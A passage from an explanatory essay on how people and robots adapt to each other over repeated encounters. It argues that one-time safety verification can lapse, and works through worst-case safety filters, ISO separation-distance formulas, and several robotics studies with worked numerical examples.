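With b = 0.1 this becomes 0.9s + 1, and the total settles at 10 centimetres. With b = 0.3 it becomes 1.1s + 1, and the total grows without limit.

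| Encounter | Total loss, b = 0 (cm) | Total loss, b = 0.1 (cm) | Total loss, b = 0.3 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 3.31 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 4.69 | 7.72 |
| 9 | 4.33 | 6.13 | 13.58 |
| Long run | 5 | 10 | No limit |

The pair with b = 0.3 exceeds the 12-centimetre allowance at the ninth encounter, while the pair with b = 0.1 never reaches it. Yet after three encounters their totals differ by only six millimetres, which ordinary variation in how a person reaches could easily hide.

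If the robot stays fixed at r = 0, the person's loss settles at 5 for any b. If the person stays fixed at e = 0, the robot gives up nothing. The runaway loss disappears in both cases, so it comes from mutual adaptation.

The value at which the engineer fixes one side matters, though. If the engineer fixes the person at 5, the habit a worker would form beside an unresponsive arm, the robot's loss rises to 7.5 with b = 0.3, and the total of 12.5 still exceeds the allowance.

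The two sides need not respond equally strongly. A robot whose b is 0.1 is safe with a worker whose b is also 0.1, but with a worker whose b is 0.9 the loss grows without limit, because long-run growth depends on the product of the two numbers, and 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.3 × 0.3. Testing the robot alone could establish its b but not whether the pair is safe.

### Four forms

A settled bad habit is a hazardous pattern that the pair reaches and then keeps. With b = 0.15 for both members, the total loss passes the allowance at the eighteenth encounter and eventually settles at 20 centimetres. The pair may therefore have settled into a hazardous pattern even when the log has stopped changing.

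In slow drift, each encounter differs little from the last, but the changes accumulate in one direction. Melman and colleagues describe a driver who feels supported and takes more risks, which leads the car to give more support and gradually replace the driver. This becomes dangerous when the car meets conditions outside its design limits and needs the driver again. Something similar could happen with rehabilitation robots, which, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out, must assist patients without over-assisting them. A patient might push less because the robot pushes more, and the robot might then push harder still.

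A cycle repeats the same sequence of states, as with the merging car that began pushing in every third morning. Averages can hide a cycle, because the mean gap over a month may look adequate even if every third gap is too small. The worker and the arm might also enter a cycle if a near miss made the worker step well back and the slow approach then began again.

A local convention works for the pair that developed it but fails with a newcomer. At the RSS workshop, McCarthy and colleagues described 14 pairs of people in which one person told the other how to build block towers. When the same towers came up again, the instructions shrank from about 60 words to 23, while accuracy rose from 89.6% to 98.9%. A robot can also learn such shorthand. If a robot arm has learned that its usual partner raises a hand to mean "keep coming", it could injure a relief worker who raises a hand to stop it, and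 investigators might blame the relief worker.

Real pairs may change more abruptly than the clearance example suggests. In another of van Zoelen's experiments, 18 people guided or followed a remotely controlled robot on a leash. Van Zoelen identified 17 types of sudden adaptation and five types of gradual adaptation. These figures don't measure how often each type occurred, but they are a reason not to rely on extrapolating a smooth trend.

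### Hard cases

The Tesla drivers learned when to expect attention reminders, but the software did not learn from them, so the adaptation was one-sided. Holding the software's behaviour constant would change nothing, and the drivers' short, frequent lapses would disappear only if they stopped learning. The lapses still fit the definition of emergent behaviour, because nobody could have predicted them from the reminder software alone or from watching the same people in an ordinary car.

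Researchers can confirm that the robot contributes to a hazard by removing it or changing how it behaves. The rise in unrelated tasks in the AAA Foundation study was not specific to automated driving, so it is not good evidence of emergent behaviour. One-sided adaptation is easier to verify than mutual adaptation because the engineer has to model only one learner.

It is harder to classify a robot that does not learn by itself but whose maker keeps changing it. In a news report excerpted by the website Human Progress, a Waymo director said the company had tried to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. If other drivers respond to the new style and Waymo then adjusts the cars again, the adaptation is mutual, but the company's engineers make the changes to the cars and the process takes months. Holding the robot fixed for the test then means keeping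 the same software version.

A fault in the robot can also combine with a habit in the human. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, programmed a simulated car to steer toward a motorcycle without warning in every automated trial. They had told the 24 drivers that the automation might fail and that they would need to intervene. The fault was in the car alone. But after a year without a failure, a driver might have stopped watching for one, and a crash would then result from both the fault and the habit. If the driver's learning were held fixed, the car would still steer toward the motorcycle, but the driver would be more likely to intervene in time.

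### Three ways to reduce the hazard

Melman and colleagues argue that designers should combine three approaches. The first is to build knowledge of how people drive into the car's algorithms and its reward function, the score the algorithms try to maximise. Their group's own driver model, which assumes that people keep risk acceptable instead of minimising it, reproduced known changes in speed and path, such as those on narrower roads. But a reward for the joint performance of car and driver may not separate the car's contribution from the driver's. The car could score well for keeping to its lane even if the driver had stopped steering.

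They therefore also want designers to predict how the car will change drivers, as with the steering support that fades at high speed. In the clearance example, the designer would have to estimate the worker's b before choosing the robot's.

These two measures reduce mismatches but don't always prevent them, so the remaining approach is to make mismatches easy to notice and correct. Melman and colleagues favour letting the driver and the car turn the same steering wheel, so that the driver can feel any disagreement. This does not help the commuter in the next lane, who has no physical connection to the car.

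The paper mentions test-track studies in which the combination outperformed designs that improved only the reward function or only the interaction, but it gives no figures. Its advice also concerns design rather than verification, because none of the three approaches bounds the remaining hazard.

### Does "emergent" add anything to "feedback loop"?

The clearance example may make "emergent" look like a grand name for a feedback loop, since two lines of algebra explain it completely. *What Is a System?* (2026) similarly treats emergence in systems in general as regularities that arise from combined interactions, not as an extra layer of the model. Fromm classifies types of emergence mainly by the feedback they involve. A manufacturer could also use the word as an excuse, calling a hazard emergent to suggest that nobody could have foreseen it when a simulation with both sides learning would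 have revealed it.

However, emergent behaviour is an outcome, not a mechanism like a feedback loop. The pairs with b = 0.1 and b = 0.3 have the same kind of loop, but only one is dangerous. The Tesla drivers' habit involved no mutual learning loop, and a local convention causes harm when a new person interrupts the loop. The word "emergent" also doesn't have to imply mystery. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of research on large systems built from independent ones, describes an account in which engineers can deduce emergent behaviour even when it is unexpected.

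The term "emergent" adds no explanation once the rules by which both sides update are written down. Before then, it is a useful reminder to study the pair as well as its members. It should not discourage anyone from trying to predict what the pair will do. Fromm associates learning and adaptation with a class of emergence labelled "not predictable (or chaotic)", but in the clearance example both sides adapt at every encounter and the ninth total can still be calculated by hand.

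## Why a one-time check does not cover repeated adaptation

An engineer who knew exactly how the worker and the arm in the clearance example respond to each other could find the dangerous pairs before they ever met. One-time verification does without that knowledge. Before deployment, engineers check a fixed robot under a fixed assumption about people, and they do not repeat the check. The argument that this leaves repeated adaptation uncovered has five steps:

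1. A verification result holds only under its assumption about people.
2. Deploying the robot changes what people do.
3. A robot that learns is no longer the robot that the engineers checked.
4. Most results cover a limited stretch of time within one encounter.
5. The result may therefore stop applying although nobody has made a mistake.

Each of the first four statements is false for some robots, which is why a one-time check is sometimes enough.

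### The assumption about people

The 75-metre gap no longer guaranteed safety once the commuter began to accelerate whenever the car signalled. Tests also depend on the assumption, even if it is unwritten, that future users will act like the people in the trial.

Some recent work lets engineers assume less. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) concerns safety filters, which let a robot's planned action through if it is safe and otherwise replace it. The paper's filters use the robot's belief state, the probabilities it currently assigns to things it cannot observe, such as a person's intentions. Earlier guarantees for such filters required accurate inference and a valid filter. The new method gives a high-probability guarantee without requiring either to be perfect, but engineers still do the verification offline, before the robot is in use.

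The problem disappears if the analysis assumes that people may take any physically possible action. For the merging car, this means assuming that the driver behind may accelerate or brake as hard as any car can, at any moment. No habit could violate this assumption, because a habit is a pattern of choices among possible actions. Such worst-case methods are more cautious, so the merging car would need a much larger gap. The assumed physical limits must also stay correct. For example, a worker who starts using a long-handled tool can reach further than the analysis allowed.

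Worst-case assumptions help less when the requirement depends on people's opinions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that mutual adaptation, shifting trust and changing social norms can make people see a robot as unsafe even when it meets its constraints. Fixed thresholds may still prevent collisions, but they are then not enough to ensure that people see the robot as safe.

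### Whether people change enough to matter

There is good evidence that people change their behaviour, at least over weeks. Drivers yielded less to an automated car over 36 encounters, and Tesla drivers learned when to expect attention reminders. Sagheb and colleagues argue that relying on any single model of a person is bound to fail. That is reasonable for a robot that tries to influence people, since it has to predict their responses. A safety proof requires less, because its assumption about human behaviour only has to cover whatever people end up doing.

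A one-time check remains valid if people have little chance to adapt to the robot, or if they adapt but still behave as the engineers assumed or more cautiously. For example, most travellers meet an airport guide robot only once, so they have little chance to adapt to it. However, engineers usually cannot tell in advance whether a robot's users will fit one of these cases.

### A changing robot can invalidate its own check

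A robot's own updates can make a safety check out of date, even if the way people respond to the robot never changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car and pedestrian. The car predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight on, and it stays clear of a circle around each predicted position. But the pedestrian also moves away from the car, more strongly as the car gets closer.

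The researchers set the circle's radius with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set a margin for future ones. They wanted the circle to contain the pedestrian for the whole encounter 90% of the time. The method achieves this if the new encounters are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

When the radius was calibrated only once and the car then changed its route, the share of encounters in which the pedestrian stayed within the circle fell to nearly zero. The outdated radius was about 0.54 in the simulation's units, while the versions that kept their guarantee settled at about 0.78. In the earlier notation, r changed while h stayed fixed. The pedestrian followed the same rule throughout but responded differently because the car now came closer.

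The pedestrian followed a very simple rule, which the researchers deliberately left out of the car's predictions. Also, a pedestrian who leaves the circle has not necessarily been hit. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and there were no collisions even with the one-time calibration. The other drones had trained in a group where every drone avoided collisions, so their behaviour barely changed when this one altered its route.

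This step of the argument fails if the robot's settings never change, if engineers have checked every setting that the learning can reach, or if a fixed and valid safety filter checks each action, whatever the robot has learned.

### From one encounter to 10,000

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, reports that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes, while deployed robots must work for days. It warns that reliability at one time scale does not guarantee reliability at another. Its examples of longer operation include the STRANDS project, whose robots ran for a combined 104 days over four deployments.

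A check with a short horizon is sometimes enough. Some proofs cover unlimited time by showing that a safe set is invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in a state from which it can avoid the bad event can always be kept in such states. A result for one encounter can also cover many if each new encounter begins under conditions that the check allowed. But when the result is a probability, a small chance of failure in each encounter accumulates over repeated encounters.

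Suppose that a check correctly finds a one-in-a-million chance of failure per encounter. A worker who takes 40 parts a day from a robot reaches 10,000 encounters in 250 working days. If the chance stays constant, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Now suppose that the chance grows by 0.05% per encounter, relative to its previous value, as the worker and the robot adapt. The separate chances then add up to

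0.000001 × (1.0005¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.0005 ≈ 0.294

and the probability of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−0.294), or 25.5%.

| Encounters so far | Chance at that encounter, if growing | Total risk, constant chance | Total risk, growing chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 in a million | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 5,000 | 12 in a million | 0.50% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 148 in a million | 1.0% | 25.5% |

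Both totals assume that encounters are independent, which is doubtful for a pair that adapts, because one outcome may affect the chance of failure at the next. The same formula holds without independence if each figure is the chance of failure given no earlier failure. If the figures are instead overall chances and the relationship between encounters is unknown, the growing total could be anywhere up to 29.4%. It would be much lower if the failures were concentrated in a few pairs.

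The growth rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on how long the growth lasts. If the growth stopped after 1,000 encounters, the total after 10,000 would be only 1.6%. None of the driver studies lasted long enough to show whether drivers' habits had levelled off.

### A lapse without a mistake

As with the commuter, a safety result can lapse even if the robot works as designed and nobody breaks a rule. The robot may still be safe, as the simulated drones were with an out-of-date calibration. But the engineers have lost their reason for confidence, because the original certificate cannot show that it is.

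### Why more newcomers do not replace longer exposure

Engineers can test a robot with real people without writing down a model of human behaviour. But these trials mostly measure how people act in their first few encounters with the robot, because participants are usually newcomers to it.

Suppose a company recruits 300,000 newcomers for ten encounters each. If the chance of failure stays at one in a million per encounter, the company should expect 3.00 failures in those three million encounters. If the chance starts there and grows by 0.05% with each encounter, it should expect 3.01. No analysis of the results could reliably tell the two cases apart.

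Following ten people for 10,000 encounters each would provide only a thirtieth as many encounters but would reveal far more about whether the chance of failure grows. The probability of seeing at least one failure would be about 10% if that chance stayed constant and 95% if it grew at the same rate in all ten human-robot pairs. In practice, engineers would have to track near misses instead of waiting for someone to get hurt. The trial would also take a year at 40 encounters a day, and the manufacturer might well have changed the robot's software by then.

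### Three methods that share one assumption

Perhaps design-time verification could cover more if engineers combined several methods. For example, in *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) used model checking, simulation and user trials to verify the same requirements, and treated any disagreement between the results as a reason to look for errors in the models.

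The robot, BERT 2, handed objects to people. It was supposed to let go only if its sensors showed that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or at least 60% in a research laboratory.

| Evidence | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | 100.0% |
| First simulation | 80% |
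| 100 user trials | 88% |
| Revised simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Revised formal model | 88.0% |

The disagreements were useful. The first formal model had left out the possibility that the robot might drop the object, while the first simulation made it drop the object far too often. The formal model also let the sensors try again until they got a correct reading, which hid their errors. After the corrections, its result was essentially the product of four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the motion software:

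0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The simulation also revealed a software crash, once in 500 runs, that never appeared in the user trials. The robot met the laboratory requirement but not the factory one, and combining methods gave the researchers stronger evidence for this conclusion than any single method could have.

However, Webster and colleagues made the same assumption about people in all three methods. In the formal model, the chance that the person would lose interest in the task was zero, and the person's gaze, grip and hand position were always correct. The simulated person behaved the same way. The ten volunteers, eight of whom had experience with robotics, practised until they had completed three handovers in a row and then did ten more. Webster and colleagues state this restriction and call it the "typical use case".

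They also checked for learning and found no significant correlation between test number (one to ten) and failures related to the person (r = 0.220, p = 0.541). This is weak evidence that people did not change much over ten handovers after practice, and it cannot show how they would behave after ten thousand.

The most important gap is that the user trials never tested the requirement that the robot must not release the object if the person is not ready. The volunteers were ready every time, so the trials also could not measure how often the sensors would mistake an unready person for a ready one, and the researchers set that rate to zero in the revised formal model. The trials therefore provided no data on unready people, such as a worker who has stopped looking at the robot after months of smooth handovers.

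Ordinary changes in people's habits could also affect the success rate. The missed pressure readings came from people who pulled more gently than usual. If such pulls became twice as common, the success rate would fall from 88% to about 81%, even if the robot stayed the same.

BERT 2 did not learn from its partners, so working with them would not change the robot. Deployment could still change the people, and agreement among the three methods could not rule this out because all three described the same attentive person. Webster and colleagues warn that failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another, and suggest extending the approach to robots in real use.

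### What current checkers take as fixed

Newer checking methods are more varied, but most still hold something fixed that repeated adaptation can change. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies, which are the programs that choose a robot's actions. It counts anything that scores a robot's behaviour as a verifier, including human judges, safety filters and neural networks that estimate whether a task succeeded.

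Formal checkers depend on a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and on accurate estimates of their current state. Checkers that use conformal prediction also need later data to be exchangeable with the calibration data. They work for a frozen policy, but training the policy against the checker changes the data the checker later receives, so a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training. Wan and colleagues make this point about the robot's training, but a person who changes in response to the robot can also break exchangeability.

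The survey also includes methods that assume much less about people's habits. One tool, SaRA, computes every position a person can reach within the robot's planning horizon. Another method, tested in simulation with recorded human motion, allows an action only if the arm can stop completely before the person could enter its range. Both rely on limits to how people can move, which stay the same as people get used to the robot.

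Wan and colleagues end their survey with nine metrics that developers should report about a verifier. One measures how well the verifier works on a different robot body, and another measures how its errors grow as the policy trains. None covers whether the people around the robot have changed since the check. The omission is understandable, since much of the survey concerns robots that handle objects with nobody nearby. But a developer could report all nine metrics and still not know whether a verifier works with experienced users.

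### Can engineers simply check again?

Repeating the verification after every change works reasonably well for changes to the robot, because software updates have dates and version numbers, and the maker can withhold an update until it passes. Gao and colleagues, for example, require validation before releasing newly trained versions of a robot's model.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how to carry a guarantee across such updates. After each round of encounters, their method recalculates the radius and adds a margin for how much the next change in the robot's behaviour could affect others. In the drone simulation, the starting radius was 8 metres, and data from the first round suggested that 1.31 metres would be enough. Those data came from a drone that kept far away, so the method moved only part of the way. It gave the drones' sensitivity to one another a value of 0.6, which made the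 next radius

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres

By the fifth update the radius was about 1.02 metres, and the guarantee had covered every step. But the method assumes that people always respond to the same robot behaviour in the same way. Their response can change when the robot takes a new route, but the method does not account for a person who responds differently to the old route after a year.

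Repeated checks also have to be practical to repeat. Webster and colleagues' final formal model took less than a minute to build and check for the success rate on a laptop. Their simulations took 69 seconds each, so running 500 of them one after another would take nearly ten hours. User trials need volunteers every time, but they supplied the failure rates that made the other two methods realistic. Rerunning the formal model with old failure rates would only reproduce the old result. Wan and colleagues find a similar trade-off across their survey, where checks that take fewer resources and can be run more often reveal less about the task when they produce a good score.

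Human change is harder to handle because no version number marks when a worker's habits change, and 50 workers may change at 50 different times. Engineers could repeat the check on a fixed schedule, but they would have to guess the interval. If the chance of failure grows by 0.05% per encounter, it doubles about every 1,390 encounters, or every seven weeks at 40 encounters a day and five days a week. An annual check would come after about seven doublings.

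Some conformal methods recalibrate continuously, which avoids having to choose an interval between checks. But their guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies over the long run and not to any particular number of encounters. Re-verification can account for changes in people only if something triggers it in time, such as a measured shift in how they act around the robot.

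## Guarantees that hold whatever the person does

The strongest reply to the case against one-time checks is a proof that covers every action a person could physically take, because no change in the person's habits can invalidate it. Christie and Losey (2025) explain in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* that a robot that is safe against the worst possible human action is safe against all the others.

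### The safety game

To find out which situations are safe in this sense, engineers treat an encounter as a game between the robot and an imagined opponent with a person's physical abilities. The robot tries to avoid the bad event and the opponent tries to cause it, so the game is zero-sum, with one player's gain being the other's loss. Engineers make the opponent hostile to cover every possible person at once, not because they think workers want a robot to hit them.

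The calculation starts from a safety margin, g(x), which measures how far the physical state x is from the bad event and is negative when the bad event is happening. (This g is standard notation and is unrelated to the rule g by which people update their strategies.) A positive margin does not guarantee safety, because a car one metre from a wall may be travelling at 30 metres per second. Engineers therefore compute a value function, V(x), which is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onward if the robot defends, and the opponent attacks, as well as possible.

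*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* gives the rule that V must satisfy, the discrete-time Isaacs equation. With u for the robot's action, v for the person's and f for the rule that moves the physical state, it is

V(x) = min { g(x), maxᵤ minᵥ V(f(x, u, v)) }

For each robot action u, the person is assumed to choose the action v that leads to the worst next state. The robot then chooses the u whose worst next state is least bad. V(x) is the smaller of that next state's value and the current margin, because later safety cannot undo a collision that is happening now. The person chooses v already knowing u, and Christie and Losey argue that a safety guarantee has to give the person this advantage.

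V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. The safe set contains every state where V(x) is zero or more. It is invariant because, from any state in the set, the robot has an action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the person does.

### A cart in an aisle

In an invented example, a robot cart drives toward a worker. Its speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of distance per time step. In each step the cart picks a new speed, at most one unit faster or slower than the last, and then both move. The worker can move up to one unit toward the cart. While the cart is moving, the margin is the gap d between them, and a gap of zero counts as just safe. A stopped cart counts as harmless, so its margin is a fixed positive number whatever the gap.

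At speed 1 the cart can stop immediately, so V = d. At speed 2 it must first slow to 1, and in that step the cart and the worker can each close the gap by one unit, so V = d − 2. At speed 3 it must first slow to 2, and in that step the gap can shrink by three units. The cart is then at speed 2, so V = (d − 3) − 2 = d − 5.

| Cart's speed | Value | Smallest safe gap | Smallest safe gap if the worker can move two units |
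|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | d − 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | d − 5 | 5 | 7 |

A safety filter uses these values to check what the cart plans to do. Suppose the cart is at speed 3 with a gap of 8 and plans to keep its speed. The next gap could be 4, where the value is −1, so the filter makes the cart slow down. With a gap of 9, the next gap could be 5, where the value is 0, so the filter allows the plan.

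Real robots are much harder to analyse. The simulated traffic scene in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* takes seven numbers to describe the positions and motion of one car and one pedestrian. A grid with 100 points for each number would have 100 trillion states. Engineers therefore often approximate V with a neural network, but the approximation lacks the guarantee that an exact solution would give.

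### Why learning does not break the guarantee

The Isaacs equation contains neither the person's strategy h nor the robot's parameters r. The person's actions may change as h changes over several months, but the minimum over v already covers every action. Learning may change r and therefore the actions the robot proposes, but the filter checks each proposal regardless of what produced it. If every encounter starts in the safe set, the guarantee holds for the ten-thousandth encounter as well as the first. The chance of failure does not build up over repeated encounters either, except from things the model leaves out, such as a broken sensor.

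A safety filter's guarantee holds only if learning cannot change the filter or anything the filter assumes about the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. If such a robot learned a new way to balance, the stopping time stored in its filter could become wrong.

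Engineers may also want to adjust the safety layer to fit people's behaviour. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks where people stand around a robot, maps those positions over time and proposes new safety settings. If the new settings gave less protection in places where workers rarely stood, the guarantee would again depend on workers' habits. It would still hold if all new settings left the robot enough distance to stop in time.

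### How far away is far enough?

Many factory robots already use a simple version of this reasoning, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows down or stops early enough that it is no longer moving when a person could reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

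S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves while reacting, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a body part can enter the sensing area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.4 seconds. With C and the measurement errors set to zero, the required distance is

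1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

If workers who know the robot well start walking at 2 metres per second, the first term rises to 1.0 and the required distance to 1.3 metres. A robot that still used 1.1 metres would touch such a worker about 0.4 seconds after detection, while still moving at roughly 0.24 metres per second. The "worst case" therefore still assumes a limit on how fast people move.

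This assumption is much safer than one about habits, because a worker can get used to a robot in a week but cannot learn to run twice as fast. Engineers can also assume a higher top speed if they accept a larger separation distance. To cover someone running at 6 metres per second, the robot in the example would need 3.3 metres, three times the original distance.

### The speeds in current standards

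ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, covers where to place safeguards such as light curtains. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the automation company Pilz, the standard sets the approach speed at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for arms. If the distance calculated at the higher speed is more than half a metre, engineers may recalculate it at 1.6, as long as the result is at least half a metre, presumably because a person farther away has to walk before reaching. The 2024 edition also has a formula for moving hazards, which gives the same 1.1 metres with the example's numbers.

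The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and ISO notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. ISO describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", which supports them as estimates of how people normally move, but not as physical limits.

For industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, has taken over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the distance formulas are now in a binding annex. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, still set the person's walking speed at 1.6 metres per second in the standard method they used as a baseline.

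A robot that follows these standards therefore remains safe under many changes in a worker's habits, such as standing closer or paying less attention, but the standards don't cover a worker who becomes comfortable enough to jog past it.

### A verified controller tested over three days

In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023) built a controller based on a worst-case limit and studied how people got used to it. Before each small movement, the robot checks a short plan consisting of the movement followed by a full stop. It computes all the space the arm would pass through and all the space the person could reach before the stop is complete, assuming only that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the two overlap, the robot skips the movement and carries out the stop it verified one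 step earlier.

In the experiment, 28 people with little or no experience of robots fetched jigsaw pieces one at a time from the base of a moving arm, in 12 trials spread over three days. The arm used the verified controller for 15 of them, and for the other 13 it stopped whenever they came within 37 centimetres of its workspace.

| Median time per trial (seconds) | Verified controller | Fixed safety zone |
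|---|---|---|
| Robot idle, first day | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| Robot idle, last day | 35.1 | 55.5 |
| Person's time to finish, first day | 146.6 | 148.1 |
| Person's time to finish, last day | 124.2 | 117.0 |

Over all trials, the verified controller reduced the robot's idle time by 36%. It made no significant difference to how quickly people finished.

The participants adapted. Both groups got faster, and one person with the verified controller began taking pieces from one side when the arm moved to the other. Another believed the robot was adapting too and was surprised to learn it was not. None of these changes required a new proof, because the proof relied only on the speed limit.

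People in both groups felt safer after 12 trials than after one. The groups did not differ significantly after the first trial, but by the end people with the fixed zone felt safer than those with the verified controller. Pereira and colleagues suggest this was because the arm stopped earlier and farther away.

Feeling safer makes workers more comfortable, but it is not evidence that they are safer, and it could make them less careful. One participant said they would have taken more care if the arm had been faster or had carried something sharp. The guarantee does not depend on such care, but it covers every possible action, which a study of 28 people cannot test, so the support for it comes from the proof. The study conditions were also favourable, with a small, slow arm and a precise motion-capture system that tracked markers people wore. With slower sensors, the robot would have to stop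 earlier.

### The cost of caution

With the verified controller, the arm still lost about a quarter of its working time to slowing and stopping, compared with about 44% with the fixed zone.

The loss can be far greater. Parma and colleagues ran a simulated arm for 15,000 seconds alongside the recorded movements of a person. The arm completed 41 laps of its task with the standard separation rule and 994 with one of their two new filters. The standard rule assumes the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, while the new filter uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm will get.

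The comparison overstates how much caution alone reduces performance, because the standard version could only slow the robot along a fixed path, while the new filter could steer it off that path. The new filter also relies on a stronger assumption about the person, that their acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and on a minimum distance of 25 centimetres to absorb the error. Finally, the simulation used recordings of people, so it could not show whether they would move differently around a faster arm.

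In traffic, a pure worst-case analysis can rule out merging altogether. If the analysis assumes that the driver behind may do anything a car can do, it must include a driver who never brakes. Once traffic ahead forces the automated car to stop, no gap is large enough to guarantee that such a driver won't hit it. The automated car must therefore either never merge or assume that drivers behind will eventually brake.

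Defenders of worst-case methods reply that designers can choose how cautious the robot is. Christie and Losey's method lets the designer narrow the range of human actions the robot plans for, so it does not focus on unrealistic ones. A robot can also narrow the range itself by inferring what a person intends. Both approaches make the robot more useful, but the guarantee then covers fewer people or depends on the inference being correct.

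### Training a robot together with its filter

A filter can keep a robot safe but leave it easy to outmanoeuvre, because someone who meets it often can learn which moves make it back off. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in competitive games. It measures a policy's exploitability, which is the gap between the result perfect play would guarantee and the policy's result against the opponent best able to beat it. If the gap is zero, no opponent can push the policy's result below that guarantee. Exploitability matters for repeated encounters because an opponent who keeps learning may play more and more like the one best able to beat the policy.

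The method first trains a filter against a simulated attacker. It then trains the robot to play with the filter switched on, and keeps using the same filter afterwards.

The theorem concerns perfect filters, which always produce a safe action and never alter one that is already safe. Suppose both players have such filters and have reached an equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing strategy. By the theorem, neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy if the filters were removed. If a better safe strategy existed, the filter would have left it unchanged, so the player could already have gained by using it in the filtered game.

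Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tried to reach the opponent's end first and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The main comparison here is with a robot whose training rounds ended whenever it broke a safety rule.

| Robot | Games won | Games without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
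| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Trained by ending unsafe rounds, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% |
| The same robot with the filter added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% |

The strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by only 11 percentage points against the robot trained with the filter, compared with 54 to 75 points against the eight alternatives. Adding the filter after training made robots safer but did little to improve their results, because they kept proposing moves that the filter had to block. In a version with separate attackers and defenders, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the robot in the table from 68.1% to 46.0%.

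The researchers also tested a real robot against a human opponent, in ten trials as the attacker and ten as the defender. As the attacker, the robot reached the line in seven trials and broke a safety rule in two. As the defender, it kept the person from scoring until time ran out in seven trials and broke a safety rule in one.

These results support training with the filter, but they do not show that the robot is safe whatever the person does. The learned filter still allowed violations in a tenth of the simulated games, though these include falls and leaving the field as well as collisions. The theorem also assumes that both players use safe strategies, and a reckless driver would not. Some of the simulated opponents were robots without filters, which is some evidence that the method works even when the theorem's assumption does not hold. Ten trials per role are too few to show what a person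 might learn over hundreds of encounters.

### People who learn that the robot always yields

The touchdown game is a pure contest, but something similar can happen when nobody is trying to win. If a commuter notices that the merging car always backs off, they may learn to close the gap every morning, and the car then stays safe but never merges.

People may have little reason to stop making a robot wait. In Pereira and colleagues' study, only one person in each group found the waiting annoying, and most felt safer when the robot waited for them.

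Defenders can reply that this makes the car less useful but not less safe. A filter blocks only actions that could lead out of the safe set, so within that set the car can be as assertive as its designers like. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a robot can learn to use this freedom well.

A robot that stops constantly gives people a reason to switch off its safeguards, and once someone bypasses the filter, its guarantee no longer applies. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at stations where they load machines by hand.

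### Harms outside the physical model

The guarantee covers only the bad event the designers wrote into g. If g measures distance, the value function contains no information about whether a person is paying attention or losing a skill.

A worker's inattention does not weaken the robot arm's guarantee against collisions, because the worst case already includes a worker who never looks up. Partial automation in cars is different because the driver is part of the safety system. The worst possible driver never takes over, so a worst-case proof would succeed only if the car could handle every situation without the driver's help.

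Harm can also occur away from the robot. A worker who has spent a year beside an arm that always stops might walk just as close to an older machine that doesn't, and be injured. The arm's guarantee would still hold, even though working beside it encouraged the habit that led to the injury.

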